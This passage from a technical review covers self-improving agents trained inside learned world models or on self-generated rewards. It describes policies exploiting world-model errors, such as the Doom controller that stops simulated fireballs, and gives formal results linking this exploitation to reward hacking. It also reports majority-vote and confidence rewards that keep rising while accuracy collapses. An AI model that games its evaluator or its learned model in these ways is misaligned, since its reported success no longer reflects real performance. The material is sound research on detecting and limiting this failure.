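| With clearer state descriptions | 52.7% | 27.6% | 39.1% |
| With an added reward for accurate predictions | 44.5% | 37.7% | 0.0% |
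| SPA | 59.8% | 70.9% | 59.6% |

Most of the improvement in Sokoban came from the clearer descriptions, while in FrozenLake it came from learning the transitions. Teaching the model to make accurate predictions before reinforcement learning worked better than rewarding them during it. Chen and colleagues suggest that the extra reward interferes with the goal of winning.

Learning the transitions also kept the agent from relying on a single approach. Before training, the model solved 47.3% of Sokoban puzzles in at least one of eight attempts. Reinforcement learning alone lowered this to 34.0%, while SPA raised it to 69.5%. SPA used no judge, because the games supplied every true state. The correction step would be harder for a robot, because its camera does not give it the exact state of a room. The predictions are also tied to the agent's own plans, and Chen and colleagues do not present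 the result as a general simulator.

### Using a world model as a practice ground

In *WebEvolver*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a web agent and a world model together, both starting from the language model Llama-3.3-70B. The agent attempted about 1,500 tasks on real websites, and the same base model judged which attempts had succeeded. The successful attempts became training examples for both the agent and the world model, which learned to predict the next page from the current page and an action such as a click.

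After two rounds, the world model replaced the web. The agent chose an action, the world model generated a page that might follow, and the agent responded to it. Fang and colleagues combined the successful simulated attempts with the real ones and trained the agent again. On real tasks, the agent could also use the world model to look several steps ahead before acting.

The system performed about 10% better than OpenWebVoyager, an earlier self-improving web agent. In the tests, GPT-4o judged whether each attempt had completed its task. It was a fairly independent judge because it came from another company and was not used in the training, although it was given only the record of the attempt. The judging during training was much less independent, because versions of one Llama model chose the actions in an imagined attempt, generated the pages and decided whether the task had succeeded.

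Fang and colleagues argue that unrealistic pages do little harm because the agent is learning to choose actions, not to predict pages. This is reasonable if an invented page merely has an unusual layout, but less so if it confirms an order that a real shop would have rejected. The world model learned from successful attempts, which probably included few rejected orders.

The workshop paper *SelfEvoWM* describes a loop that looks for such errors and repairs them. It builds on Ctrl-World, a world model for robot arms, and takes its starting scenes from DROID, a dataset of real robot recordings. The system proposes a goal and generates a video of the robot pursuing it. A vision-language model checks whether the video is physically consistent and locates any failure. The system then builds a similar scene in simulation to produce extra training data for the world model.

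The judge is separate from the world model, and the corrections come from a simulator, so this loop gets more outside information than WebEvolver's imagined attempts do. However, the vision-language model's verdicts changed with the wording of the question and the camera angle. Retrieval of starting scenes also collapsed, and errors persisted where objects touched. *SelfEvoWM* describes a design and its early failures but gives no performance figures.

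*SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) describes a Gemini-based agent that plays games from the screen image, using a keyboard and mouse. To improve without new human demonstrations, the agent practises tasks generated by a second Gemini model, which should be achievable from the current situation. A third Gemini model scores a video of each attempt from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success, and the agent then trains on its scored attempts. The team adjusted the scoring instructions until the scores agreed with people's preferences on a small set of videos.

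The first tests took place in ASKA, a Viking survival game that SIMA 2 had not seen in training. The agent initially scored at least 50 on fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks. It eventually passed 50 on all of them, with a higher average than experienced human players. The same Gemini judge that produced these figures also guided the training, so some of the improvement may exist only in its scores. In a better test, people gave the improved agent a series of instructions for advancing through the game. It built a shelter within an hour, getting much further than the original SIMA 2.

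The team also had the agent practise inside Genie 3, a world model that generates scenes a user can walk through. After practice in urban scenes, the agent's scores rose on nearly all the practice tasks, often by 25 points or more. They also rose on most tasks in natural landscapes, where it had not practised. The Gemini judge scored these attempts too. Training changed the agent but not Genie 3, so mistakes in the generated scenes remained.

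### Proposers and solvers

In SIMA 2 and WebEvolver, nothing rewards the task setter for setting better tasks. Another group of systems trains a proposer along with the solver that attempts its tasks. The proposer earns most for tasks of middling difficulty. If the solver succeeds in a fraction p of its attempts, a typical reward is

1 − |2p − 1|.

If the solver makes eight attempts at a task, the proposer gets a reward of 1 for four successes, 0.25 for one, and 0 for none or all eight. As the solver improves, old tasks bring less reward and the proposer has to find harder ones. But this reward measures only difficulty, so the system still needs a way to decide which attempts succeeded.

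In Absolute Zero (Zhao and colleagues, 2025), one language model proposes small programs and also solves problems about them. In some problems, the model gets a program and its input and must predict the output, much as a forward model predicts a result. In others, it gets the program and its output and must find a possible input, like an inverse model. Running the program checks either answer, and this check stays correct however strong the model becomes.

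R-Zero replaces the computer with a vote. The solver answers the same question several times, and the most common answer counts as correct. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *G-Zero* that this limits R-Zero to questions with definite answers. The vote can also be wrong. If the right answer is 15 but six out of ten attempts give 12, training makes 12 more common. SWIRL has the same weakness, since two models can agree and both be mistaken.

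Explorer-Zero, from October 2026, has the proposer carry out each task before setting it, so every task is achievable. In one run in ALFWorld, the text-based household, the proposer took a plate from a cabinet, cooled it in the fridge and put it back. The system saved the state of the household after the cooling and again at the end. It then reset the household and gave the solver only a description of the task. The solver succeeds if its final state matches the proposer's saved final state, so no model has to judge the result. But if the description leaves out a change that the proposer made, a solver that follows it exactly would fail.

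A solver that fails the task still earns partial credit for the intermediate states it reaches. Its reward is the fraction of subtasks it completed, so completing one of two earns half the full reward. GRPO needs differences in reward within a group of attempts, but at a success rate of 1%, all 16 attempts in a group fail about 85% of the time. With partial credit, failed attempts that complete different numbers of subtasks still earn different rewards. The scheme works less well for the plate task, which has only one subtask, because a solver that cools the plate but never returns it earns as much as one that finishes.

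Liu and colleagues compared Explorer-Zero with R-Zero and with Self-Challenging, in which a fixed model writes both the tasks and the programs that check them. They used agents with 4 billion parameters on ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, and an agent with 30 billion on AppWorld, a set of simulated apps for jobs such as making playlists and sharing bills.

| Training | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | AppWorld |
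|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1% | 7.0% | 25.2% |
| R-Zero | 24.3% | 24.8% | 47.3% |
| Self-Challenging | 66.4% | 35.7% | 51.9% |
| Explorer-Zero | 85.1% | 42.9% | 59.7% |
| Human-written tasks | 95.7% | 49.6% | 62.7% |
| Explorer-Zero, then human-written tasks | 98.6% | 63.3% | 69.2% |

These results come from the benchmarks' own tests, so they don't depend on the checks used in training. In AppWorld, Explorer-Zero performed nearly as well as training on human-written tasks, and combining the two gave the best results on every benchmark.

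Another experiment compared proposer designs. The one-shot proposer writes a task without exploring, and the most common final state among the solver's attempts counts as correct. The interactive proposer carries out the task first. The ALFWorld figures here come from a different set of test tasks.

| Proposer | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot | 59.3% | 4.8% | 29.5% |
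| Interactive | 65.7% | 24.7% | 45.8% |
| Interactive, with subtasks | 84.3% | 42.9% | 59.7% |

In ScienceWorld, the agent trained with the one-shot proposer did slightly worse than the untrained agent. Exploring before setting a task helped in every environment, and subtasks added another 14 to 19 percentage points.

The contribution of the saved final states is less clear. In Liu and colleagues' version of R-Zero, the proposer also explored before setting a task, but the check was a vote among the solver's final states. R-Zero scored 24.8% in ScienceWorld and 47.3% in AppWorld, about the same as the interactive proposer without subtasks. In these two environments, a saved state therefore gave a visible advantage only when it also supplied intermediate checks. Saved states had a large advantage in ALFWorld, but the two figures come from different test sets.

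Explorer-Zero trains an agent, not a world model. The system must be able to reset the environment and compare its states exactly. Simulated apps meet both conditions, but a physical setting such as a messy kitchen doesn't.

### Training the judge as well

Many tasks, such as giving advice, have no final state to compare. A fixed judge can score the answers, but it stops being useful once the solver's answers differ in ways it can't detect. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon et al., 2026) therefore trains the judge along with the solver and a challenger that writes the tasks.

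If the judge learned from its own scores, it would reinforce its own mistakes. J-Zero instead trains it on pairs of answers whose order follows from how the system produced them. In one kind of pair, the solver's answer ranks above the challenger's, because only the solver has trained to answer well. In the other, the solver answers a task both in one go and in parts that the challenger then combines, and the combined answer ranks higher. If J(y) is the judge's score for answer y, training reduces

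−log σ(J(y⁺) − J(y⁻)),

where y⁺ is the answer that ranks higher and σ converts the difference into a probability.

J-Zero scored 4.2 points higher than the baselines on average across eleven benchmarks with checkable answers, and 8.0 points higher across three without them. It kept improving for at least ten rounds, while the baselines got worse after two. Chu and colleagues attribute most of this to training the judge. The gains on the checkable benchmarks make it unlikely that the solver only learned to get high scores from its judge.

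The ranking of each pair is still assumed. Combining partial answers can introduce contradictions, and the challenger may sometimes give the better answer. The method also depends on more outside information than "zero data" suggests, because the judge starts as an existing reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2.

G-Zero, one of the baselines, uses no judge. A proposer writes a question and a hint, and G-Zero ranks the answer written with the hint above the one written without it. The proposer's reward is the amount by which the hint lowers the probability of the original answer. This measures how much the hint changes the answer, whether or not it improves it, so a misleading hint can earn a high reward. G-Zero also discards the half of the pairs with the largest changes, partly to keep training stable. A simplified version provably approaches the best policy, up to an error that grows with the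 number of wrongly ranked pairs.

### A test in unfamiliar games

*GameBoyWorlds* (Ashok, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can improve by practising in games without instructions, demonstrations or rewards. The benchmark covers five series of Game Boy games, with 500 short tasks such as unlocking a door or winning a battle. An agent can practise only in the first game of each series, but it is tested on tasks from both that game and another. A program determines success by comparing frames from the game, so the agent's own judgement doesn't affect its final score.

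In self-evaluated practice, the agent looked at the screen, proposed a task, attempted it and judged the result. If it judged the attempt successful, it practised the task again from slightly different starting points. It then trained to imitate the attempts it had judged successful. This lowered its performance on the test tasks. So did using a standard world model, which predicted the screen after each possible button press so that the agent could choose which button to press.

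A likely reason is that the agents had trouble reading the screen. Even the best model without extra training, Gemini-3.6-Flash, completed only 49.3% of the tasks, and it often misjudged where objects were. Errors like these also make an agent worse at judging whether it has completed a task, such as opening a door.

SIMA 2's success in ASKA is compatible with this result. Its agent had already learned from a large amount of human play in other games, and people's preferences had shaped its judge's scoring instructions. SIMA 2's reported scores also came mostly from that judge, whereas GameBoyWorlds used a separate check. Ashok and colleagues tested only one simple form of practice, without training the agent to propose better tasks.

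Another method did somewhat better. It rewarded an agent for reaching screens unlike those it had seen before, then had a vision-language model write a guide to the game from the most unusual sequences. With these guides, task completion rose by up to 22% in some games and fell by 30% in the worst case.

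## Does training inside an imperfect world model reward its errors?

An agent that trains inside a world model can learn to exploit the model's errors. The four views differ on how serious this is. If internal checks or known laws catch most errors, a policy can train in the model for a long time without new trials. On the third view it can't, because training keeps steering the policy towards the errors that the checks miss.

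### An agent that put out fireballs

*World Models*, a 2018 paper by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber, gives the best-known example. Their agent played a scene from the video game Doom in which monsters throw fireballs across a room. The score is the number of time steps the agent survives, up to 2,100. A world model learned the scene from 10,000 rollouts of a random policy, and a controller with only 1,088 parameters then trained entirely inside that model.

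In early experiments, the controller found a way of moving that kept the model's monsters from firing. When a fireball did start to form, the controller could move in a way that made the fireball disappear. Neither trick works in the real game. The controller also received the model's hidden state as an input, much as if a player could read the game's memory, and this made the model's flaws easier to find.

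Ha and Schmidhuber responded by making the model's predictions more random, using a setting called temperature. The table shows the average scores of agents trained at each temperature.

| Temperature | Score in the world model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

A random policy scores 210 in the real game, so the agents with nearly perfect scores in the world model had learned nothing useful. The controller did not always have to exploit the model to get such scores. At a temperature of 0.10, the model's monsters never fire, whatever the agent does. More randomness made exploits less reliable and the simulated game harder. But choosing the temperature by the score in the world model would have meant picking the worst one, and finding the best required testing agents in the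 real game.

### When two models rank policies differently

*World Models* described the problem without defining it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a formal definition. A transition model T specifies the probability of each next state for every state and action. The value J_T(π) is the total reward that policy π can expect under T, where a reward t steps ahead counts γ^t times as much as an immediate one. The discount γ is at least 0 and less than 1. Let T be the real transition model and T′ the learned one. They are exploitable if some pair of policies π and π′ satisfies

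J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π).

Suppose pushing a door's handle opens the door 80% of the time, and tapping beside the hinge never does. If the learned model predicts success rates of 80% for pushing and 95% for tapping, it wrongly ranks the tapping policy above the pushing policy.

The definition adapts one that Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed for reward hacking in 2022. There the transitions stay the same and the reward changes. Reward functions R and R′ are hackable if some pair of policies satisfies

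J_R(π) > J_R(π′) and J_R′(π′) > J_R′(π).

Both definitions depend only on how the model ranks policies. A model that overestimates every policy's value by 20% is not exploitable, because the ranking stays the same. A model that is accurate to within 1% can still be exploitable if it ranks two policies with similar values in the wrong order.

### Why small errors are enough

The main theorem in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* is that almost any two different transition models are exploitable when the set of policies contains an open set. This means that at least one policy in the set stays in it after any small change to its action probabilities. The exceptions are equivalent models, which rank all policies in the same order, and trivial models, which give every policy the same value.

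The proof compares two gradients. The gradient of J_T at a policy gives how fast the real value changes as each action probability changes, and the gradient of J_T′ does the same for the value in the learned model. Suppose a policy has two adjustable probabilities, the real gradient is (1, 0) and the learned model's is (0.8, 0.6). A small step in the direction (1, −2) changes the real value at a rate of 1·1 + 0·(−2) = 1 and the value in the learned model at a rate of 0.8·1 + 0.6·(−2) = −0.4. The new policy is therefore better than the original in reality but worse in the model. Such a direction exists whenever both gradients are nonzero and point in different directions.

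In the remaining case, the gradients point the same way throughout the open set. In a finite environment, a policy's value is a ratio of two polynomials in its action probabilities, and the values of such a function in a small region determine its values everywhere. The gradients must then point the same way for all policies, so the two models rank policies identically and are equivalent.

The theorem also applies to policies close to the best one, so the misranked policies are not all bad ones that training never reaches. A small change in the probabilities causes only a small change in value, so the policies within any fixed margin of the best one contain an open set. The theorem applies to nearly deterministic policies as well.

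A finite list of policies, such as ten saved versions of a robot's controller, contains no open set, so an imperfect model may rank all ten correctly. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* looks for conditions that guarantee such a model exists and gives a counterexample to the obvious ones. The counterexample is less worrying than it sounds, because every transition model in it ranks the three policies in the same order, so errors in the model cannot change the ranking.

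An exploitable model can still be useful for training. In the example with two probabilities, training inside the model follows the gradient (0.8, 0.6), and a small step in that direction raises the real value at a rate of 0.8. A small step lowers the real value only where the model's gradient and the real gradient are more than 90 degrees apart. The theorem proves that a misranked pair exists, but not that training will find it or that the difference in value is large.

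### Exploitation as a kind of reward hacking

Any case of model exploitation also gives a case of reward hacking. Suppose policy π′ has a higher value than policy π in the model but a lower value in the real world. Let F_π be a table of how often π takes each action in each state in the real world, with later visits discounted. A policy's value is the sum of each entry in its table times the reward for that entry. Let R′ = F_π′ − F_π be a new reward. Under R′, the value of π′ exceeds that of π by the sum of the squared entries of F_π′ − F_π, which is positive. The real reward and R′ therefore rank the two policies in opposite orders, which makes this pair of rewards hackable. For these two policies, the wrong model has the same effect on the ranking as a wrong reward.

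Rewards can be hackable even when the world model has no errors. Suppose a robot should press the red button, but the proxy rewards it for pressing the blue one. The true reward and the proxy are a hackable pair. Both depend only on which button the robot presses, not on what happens next, so under either reward, a policy that always presses red has the same value in every transition model. An error in the world model therefore couldn't produce this swap, nor would a perfect model prevent it.

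### How far ahead a policy can safely plan

Small misrankings may not matter in practice. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* therefore calls two models ε-exploitable only if each prefers a different policy by more than ε. Let δ be the model error, meaning the largest share of probability that the learned model puts on the wrong next states, over all states and actions. Let the reward at each step lie between 0 and 1. The effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of steps that affect a decision. The models are not ε-exploitable if this horizon is at most

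H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

With a model error of 0.01 and a tolerance of 1, the safe horizon is (2 + √400)/2 = 11 steps, which corresponds to a discount of 10/11, or about 0.91.

In the worst case, the learned model mistakes a risky action for a safe one, and vice versa. Suppose a robot earns 1 at each step while it works. It has a safe button and a risky one that breaks it permanently with probability 0.01 at each press, and the learned model swaps the two. At a horizon of 11, always pressing the safe button is worth 11, and always pressing the risky one is worth 11/(1 + 10 × 0.01) = 10. The learned model reverses these values, so a different button is better in each model, by a margin of 1. No other pair of models with the same δ can rank two policies in opposite orders by more than 1 in both models, because the value of a single policy can differ between them by at most 1.

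A simpler rule, slightly stricter than the exact formula, requires that

1/(1 − γ) < √(ε/δ).

It gives 10 steps instead of 11 for the same numbers. Many reinforcement learning systems use a discount of 0.99, which gives a horizon of 100. The model error must then be below 0.0001 for a tolerance of 1. If the error stays at 0.01, the exact bound allows each model to rank the wrong policy higher by almost 50, when no policy can have a value above 100.

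Current robot world models are far from meeting this standard, partly because δ measures the worst error anywhere. If a model is perfect except that it always predicts a bolted door will open, δ is 1 and the safe horizon is two steps. If it predicts a single exact picture, any difference from the true picture makes δ 1. The proofs cover only finite sets of states and actions, whereas camera images can vary continuously. The theorem also may not apply to a neural network with fewer weights than its environment has states, because the policies it can represent contain no open set. These results explain why long rollouts are risky, but they can't predict how much a particular robot's performance will drop.

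### World models that expect success

Robot world models often learn mainly from successful demonstrations, so their errors tend to favour success. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) altered the actions in successful demonstrations, for example by opening the gripper too early, and ran the altered actions to see which failed. In one group of simulated tasks, the released model Cosmos Policy rated 79% of 484 such failures as likely successes. It distinguished successes from failures no better than chance. *GroundedDream* (2026) reports that two other world models overestimated success most for the weakest policies, which made good and bad policies look more alike.

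Random errors would do less harm than systematic ones. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) proves that zero-mean reward noise leaves the direction of training correct on average, and that more rollouts reduce the noise's effect. More rollouts don't correct a systematic error, such as a model predicting success every time the gripper opens too early.

### WoVR: training a robot in generated video

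Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *WoVR*, show a robot failing to grasp an object after the world model predicted a successful grasp. They train vision-language-action policies, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. A video model with about five billion parameters predicts the next frames from each block of actions. A small classifier decides whether a predicted frame shows the finished task, and GRPO updates the policy using that result as the reward. The policy therefore receives a reward if the video shows a successful grasp, even when the same actions would fail on a real robot.

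WoVR has three defences against the world model's errors. First, the video model always receives the first real frame along with its latest predictions, which reduces drift. Second, some rollouts start from key frames, which are recorded moments shortly before the policy usually fails. The model can then predict the grasp of a cup, for example, without first predicting the whole approach. Third, after some training in the model, the new policy runs in the real environment and the model trains on the results.

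The main tests used LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, in place of the real environment. The policies began by imitating either one demonstration per task or the full set. Each method that went beyond imitation could use 2,500 trajectories from LIBERO per group of tasks. WMPO is an earlier method that also trains policies in a world model.

| Training | One demonstration per task | Full set of demonstrations |
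|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 40.5% | 88.1% |
| Reinforcement learning in LIBERO itself | 44.6% | 89.7% |
| WMPO | 50.9% | 92.4% |
| WoVR | 69.5% | 96.0% |

An imperfect model was thus more useful than the limited real trials alone, because it could turn them into many more practice attempts. The next comparison averages results over two of LIBERO's four task groups, where training starts from one demonstration per task.

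| Version of WoVR | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 50.0% |
| World model trained on 1,500 trajectories from the starting policy | 75.8% |
| World model trained on 2,500 trajectories from the starting policy | 77.5% |
| 1,500 from the starting policy and 1,000 from the improved one, no key frames | 79.7% |
| The same data, with key frames | 82.5% |

Most of the gain came from a world model that had not been trained on the improved policy's trajectories, so the model's errors clearly did not make training useless. But before retraining, the success rate in the world model could keep rising while the rate in LIBERO lagged behind. The two rates agreed better after the model was trained on the improved policy's trajectories. With the same amount of data, using these trajectories gave a result five percentage points higher than using extra ones from the starting policy.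 Key frames added about three percentage points.

Jiang and colleagues tested WoVR on two physical robot arms, with three tasks per arm and 30 trials per task. On a Franka arm, WoVR raised average success from 51.1% to 80.0%, while WMPO reached 64.5%. On the less precise Piper arm, WoVR raised it from 15.5% to 28.9%, while WMPO reached 18.9%. The Franka result is strong evidence that training in the world model can transfer to physical robots. WoVR's lead over WMPO on the Piper is only nine successes in 90 trials, which could be partly luck. The Piper policies still failed most of the time, and folding a towel succeeded in only 20% of trials.

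### HaWMPO: discounting doubtful predictions

Instead of correcting the world model, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, estimate how far each predicted clip can be trusted. They had a world model predict clips of eight frames from recorded actions and compared them with the frames that really followed. Four measures went into the comparison: visual similarity, depth, motion and image quality. A separate network then learned to estimate the resulting hallucination score H, from 0 to 1, without seeing the real frames. During training in the world model, the reward R becomes

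R̂ = (1 − αH)·R,

where α sets the strength of the discount. With α = 0.3, a success with H = 0.8 earns 0.76 and one with H = 0.1 earns 0.97.

The formula's discount can't correct a false failure, which still earns 0. A false success still earns at least 0.7, more than a true failure does. If one attempt in a group of eight is a false success and the other seven earn 0, GRPO's rescaling cancels the discount completely. The discount helps only when a group contains successes with different scores.

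The score worked well in a small test, reaching an AUROC of 0.94 on 50 clips that people had checked for hallucinations. Image quality alone reached 0.31, which is worse than chance, so the better-looking clips in this sample were more often the ones with hallucinations.

The effect on policies was mixed. In the next table, the version without the score is the team's reproduction of WoVR, which leaves out retraining on the new policy's data.

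| LIBERO tasks | Before reinforcement learning | Without the score | With the score, α = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 61.5% | 69.2% | 77.2% |
| Object | 36.3% | 49.6% | 52.2% |
| Goal | 48.2% | 64.0% | 61.6% |
| Average | 48.7% | 60.9% | 63.7% |

With α = 1, success on Goal rose to 66.2%. The best strength therefore depends on the task, and finding it required tests outside the world model. Success on the Object tasks also fluctuated during training, and after 120 steps the version without the score had the higher success rate, 54.2% against 52.8%.

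On a physical G1 robot, HaWMPO succeeded in 32 of 40 trials, compared with 29 for the WoVR baseline and 27 for the starting policy. The three-trial difference from WoVR is too small to show that the score helped. The scoring network stays fixed while the policy changes, so the policy could eventually produce false successes that the network does not detect.

### Shorter rollouts

The simplest defence against growing errors is to keep rollouts short. Michael Janner and colleagues did this in MBPO (2019), starting each rollout from a state in real data. This requires real states, but no new trial for each rollout. WoVR's key frames work on the same principle. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found only small differences between predicted and actual rewards on one simulated task, swinging up a two-link pendulum. It suggests the differences were small because the method predicts only a short way ahead and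 makes a new plan at every step.

A short rollout doesn't help when the first prediction is already wrong, as with the bolted door. Ignoring distant rewards can also make an agent neglect the outcome of a long task. At a discount factor of 0.91, a reward 50 steps away counts for less than 1% of its value. A robot that acts ten times a second takes those 50 steps in five seconds, and many tasks take longer than that.

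### Pessimistic planning

Pessimistic methods keep the policy away from places where the model may be wrong. *MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) divides all combinations of state and action into known and unknown, and counts one as known only if the model's error there is guaranteed to be below a threshold. An unknown combination sends the agent to a state called HALT, where it receives a large negative reward forever. The paper proves that a policy's value in this pessimistic model can exceed its real value by only a small amount, which depends on the model's errors in the known region and in the starting states.

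The guarantee prevents large overestimates, but not every misranking of policies. If the best route to a cup passes through a position that the data don't cover, training favours a worse route. The loss is greatest when the best policy reaches positions outside the data early.

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, subtract a penalty instead of ending the rollout:

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ·u(s, a).

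Here u estimates the model's error and λ sets the penalty's strength. Suppose a tap beside the hinge has a predicted value of 10 and a total penalty of 8, while pushing the handle has a predicted value of 7 and a penalty of 1. After subtracting the penalties, the push scores 6 and the tap scores 2. A policy can still cross an uncertain region briefly if the reward is large enough.

The penalized value is a lower bound on the real value if u is never smaller than the true error and λ is large enough. In practice, Yu and colleagues estimated u from the model's predicted variance, which can be smaller than the true error. Both methods learn from a fixed set of recorded outcomes and need no new trials while the policy trains.

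Later work on robots found that the estimate can be too small. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) applies the penalty to robots, using disagreement within an ensemble of models as u. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) tested this estimate on data from a four-legged robot. The disagreement was larger where the errors were larger, but it was too small even for predictions one step ahead. It also failed to grow with the errors in longer rollouts, because the released program fed each model the ensemble's average prediction instead of that model's own. The study trained no policy, so the practical effect is unknown.

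*Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) trained policies with a penalty based on ensemble disagreement. Without the penalty, a policy earned more reward in the world model but visited more uncertain states. A stronger penalty narrowed the gap between reward in the model and reward in a physics simulator, but also lowered reward in the model. This kind of penalty misses any mistake that the whole ensemble shares.

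### Retraining on what the policy now does

The third defence is to correct the model with outcomes from the policy exploiting it, which requires new real trials. WoVR does this once, and VLAW uses a policy's real failures in the same way. According to the survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), World-VLA-Loop also feeds the updated policy's rollouts back to the model, because a fixed model is wrong most often in states that only the updated policy visits.

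The most detailed evidence comes from *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality* (Kieto, 2026), which trained a policy for a five-against-five hero battle game using imagined episodes of 1,400 steps. In real games against the policy supplied with the game, the policy trained only in the world model won no games at first. Changes to the rewards and longer episodes raised its win rate to 33.7%. Both results are from the side that the game favours, and neither version ever won from the other side.

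Further training then collapsed repeatedly. In tests of 60 real games, the policy rose to about 30 wins and fell to between zero and eight within four to six updates. No measurement inside the world model revealed these collapses, and none correlated with real wins more strongly than 0.37 in either direction. Kills and deaths in real games did track wins, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.82. Training was rewarding the model's errors. The model gave too much reward for gaining experience safely, and the training reward penalised deaths, so the policy was learning to avoid fights.

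Kieto stopped the collapse and raised the win rate to 70.2% by removing the penalty for deaths, adding one for moving away from the policy with the best record in real games, and continuing to train the world model on the current policy's real games. Before this retraining, the world model predicted 1.79 times as many fallen towers as actually occurred in the final policy's games. Afterwards, the ratio was 1.16.

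To measure the effect of the better model alone, Kieto trained the same policy, which won 53% of its games, inside a frozen copy of each model. Its win rate ended at 49.0% with the old model and 58.2% with the retrained one. The retrained model's remaining errors may still have shaped how the policy played. Heroes died less than half as often in that model as in real games, where the policy lost 3.3 heroes for every enemy it killed. Kieto treats the link between these two findings as an inference, since the policy already played recklessly before the loop began.

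The policy's own failures may be less useful as real data than failures made by altering successful demonstrations. Xu and colleagues compared the two, using equal numbers for each task. After training on the altered demonstrations, the model assigned successes a value 0.124 higher than failures on average, compared with only 0.014 after training on the policy's own failures. An altered demonstration shows how a different action changes the outcome from the same starting point, which an isolated failure does not.

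On a physical arm, this method reduced the number of failures that the model predicted as successes from 27 of 30 to 10 of 30. The model also became better at ranking successes above failures, so the improvement did not come only from predicting failure more often. In the simulated tasks used for training, however, the share of successful attempts that the model predicted as failures rose from 31% to 38%. The robot's average success rate across all the simulated tasks hardly changed, at 96.6% compared with 96.8%.

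Deciding which policy to keep also requires real trials. Kieto's project used about 38,000 of its roughly 46,000 real games to choose between versions of the policy, far more than it used to retrain the world model.

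## Do self-generated rewards keep tracking the truth?

Just as a policy can exploit the errors of a world model, a world model in training can exploit the errors of whatever scores its predictions. SWIRL, whose rewards come from its own two models, scored slightly lower in its third round than in its second. Three rounds are too few to show what happens when a system trains for a long time on its own rewards.

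The best measurements come from language models that answer maths questions. Researchers hide the correct answers from the training process and use them only to measure accuracy, so they can see when the reward stops tracking the truth. This is only indirect evidence about world models. Voting among answers relies on separate attempts giving exactly the same answer, and two predicted images almost never match, so the method has no simple equivalent for images. But the same feedback loop applies to world models. If a system rewards outputs that it already finds probable, or that its own judge accepts, training makes those outputs more common whether or not they are true. SWIRL's first phase creates this kind of loop by rewarding a predicted image according to the inverse model's confidence in the action.

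### Rising reward, falling accuracy

A majority-vote reward, like the one in R-Zero, gives 1 to every attempt that matches the model's most common answer. A confidence reward instead scores each attempt by the probabilities the model gave to its own words.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, compared both kinds of reward with training on true answers. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a language model with 1.7 billion parameters, on about 17,000 maths problems and tested it on problems from the AIME and AMC competitions. At first, the majority-vote reward worked at least as well as true answers. Later, the reward kept rising while accuracy on the competition problems fell. Combining the most stable settings they found only delayed this collapse to about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the training problems.

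More attempts per question make a vote more reliable, but they also made the collapse happen sooner. It happened within 180 steps with 32 attempts and within 220 steps with 16, while runs with eight or fewer lasted the whole first pass. A penalty for moving away from the starting model delayed the collapse by only about 40 steps. Larger models were not safer either, since the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 became unstable sooner than the 1.7-billion-parameter version.

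The team tried five rewards, which failed in different ways.

| Reward | What earns a high score | What happened during training |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | The most common final answer | Accuracy declined slowly |
| Self-certainty | Word probabilities far from uniform | Accuracy declined slowly |
| Probability | A high product of word probabilities | Answers became too short |
| Token-level entropy | Little uncertainty about each next word | Text became repetitive |
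| Trajectory-level entropy | A high average log-probability of the words used | Text became repetitive |

Rewarding a model for the probability it assigns to its whole answer favours short answers, because the probabilities of the words are multiplied together. If each word has a probability of 0.9, the product is 0.35 for ten words and 0.00003 for a hundred. Averaging over the words removes this advantage, but repeating a phrase then raises the average, because repeated phrases are very easy to predict. A video model rewarded for its own confidence would probably have a similar incentive to predict that nothing moves.

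### How a majority becomes certain

He and colleagues explain the early gains and the later failures by sharpening, which means that training makes a model more certain of what it already believed. Their theory concerns a single question. Let p be the share of attempts that give the majority answer, and let β be the weight of a penalty for moving away from the current model. If training fully optimised the reward minus this penalty, the new share would be

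p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

In other words, each full update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β).

Suppose a model answers each of two questions many times. On the first, 60% of its answers are right. On the second, 60% are the same wrong answer and 40% are right. With β = 1, one update multiplies the odds of each majority answer by 2.72, from 1.5 to 4.08, which raises its share from 60% to 80%.

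| Full updates | Right on question 1 | Right on question 2 | Average reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 40% | 0.60 | 50% |
| 1 | 80% | 20% | 0.80 | 50% |
| 2 | 92% | 8% | 0.92 | 50% |
| 3 | 97% | 3% | 0.97 | 50% |
| 4 | 99% | 1% | 0.99 | 50% |

The model becomes certain of both answers at the same rate, and the rewards on the two questions are identical throughout, so they can't be used to tell which answer is wrong.

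The theorem states that p approaches 1 if the majority answer never changes and every update makes some progress. A real training step moves p only part of the way. When the team trained on four problems separately, with 1,024 attempts per step, the majority answer's share rose from between 7% and 15% to at least 98.5% after 50 steps. In another test, they trained on 25 problems one at a time, using a confidence reward. On 22 of them, the model only became more confident in the answer it had preferred at the start, whether right or wrong.

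### What sharpening leaves unexplained

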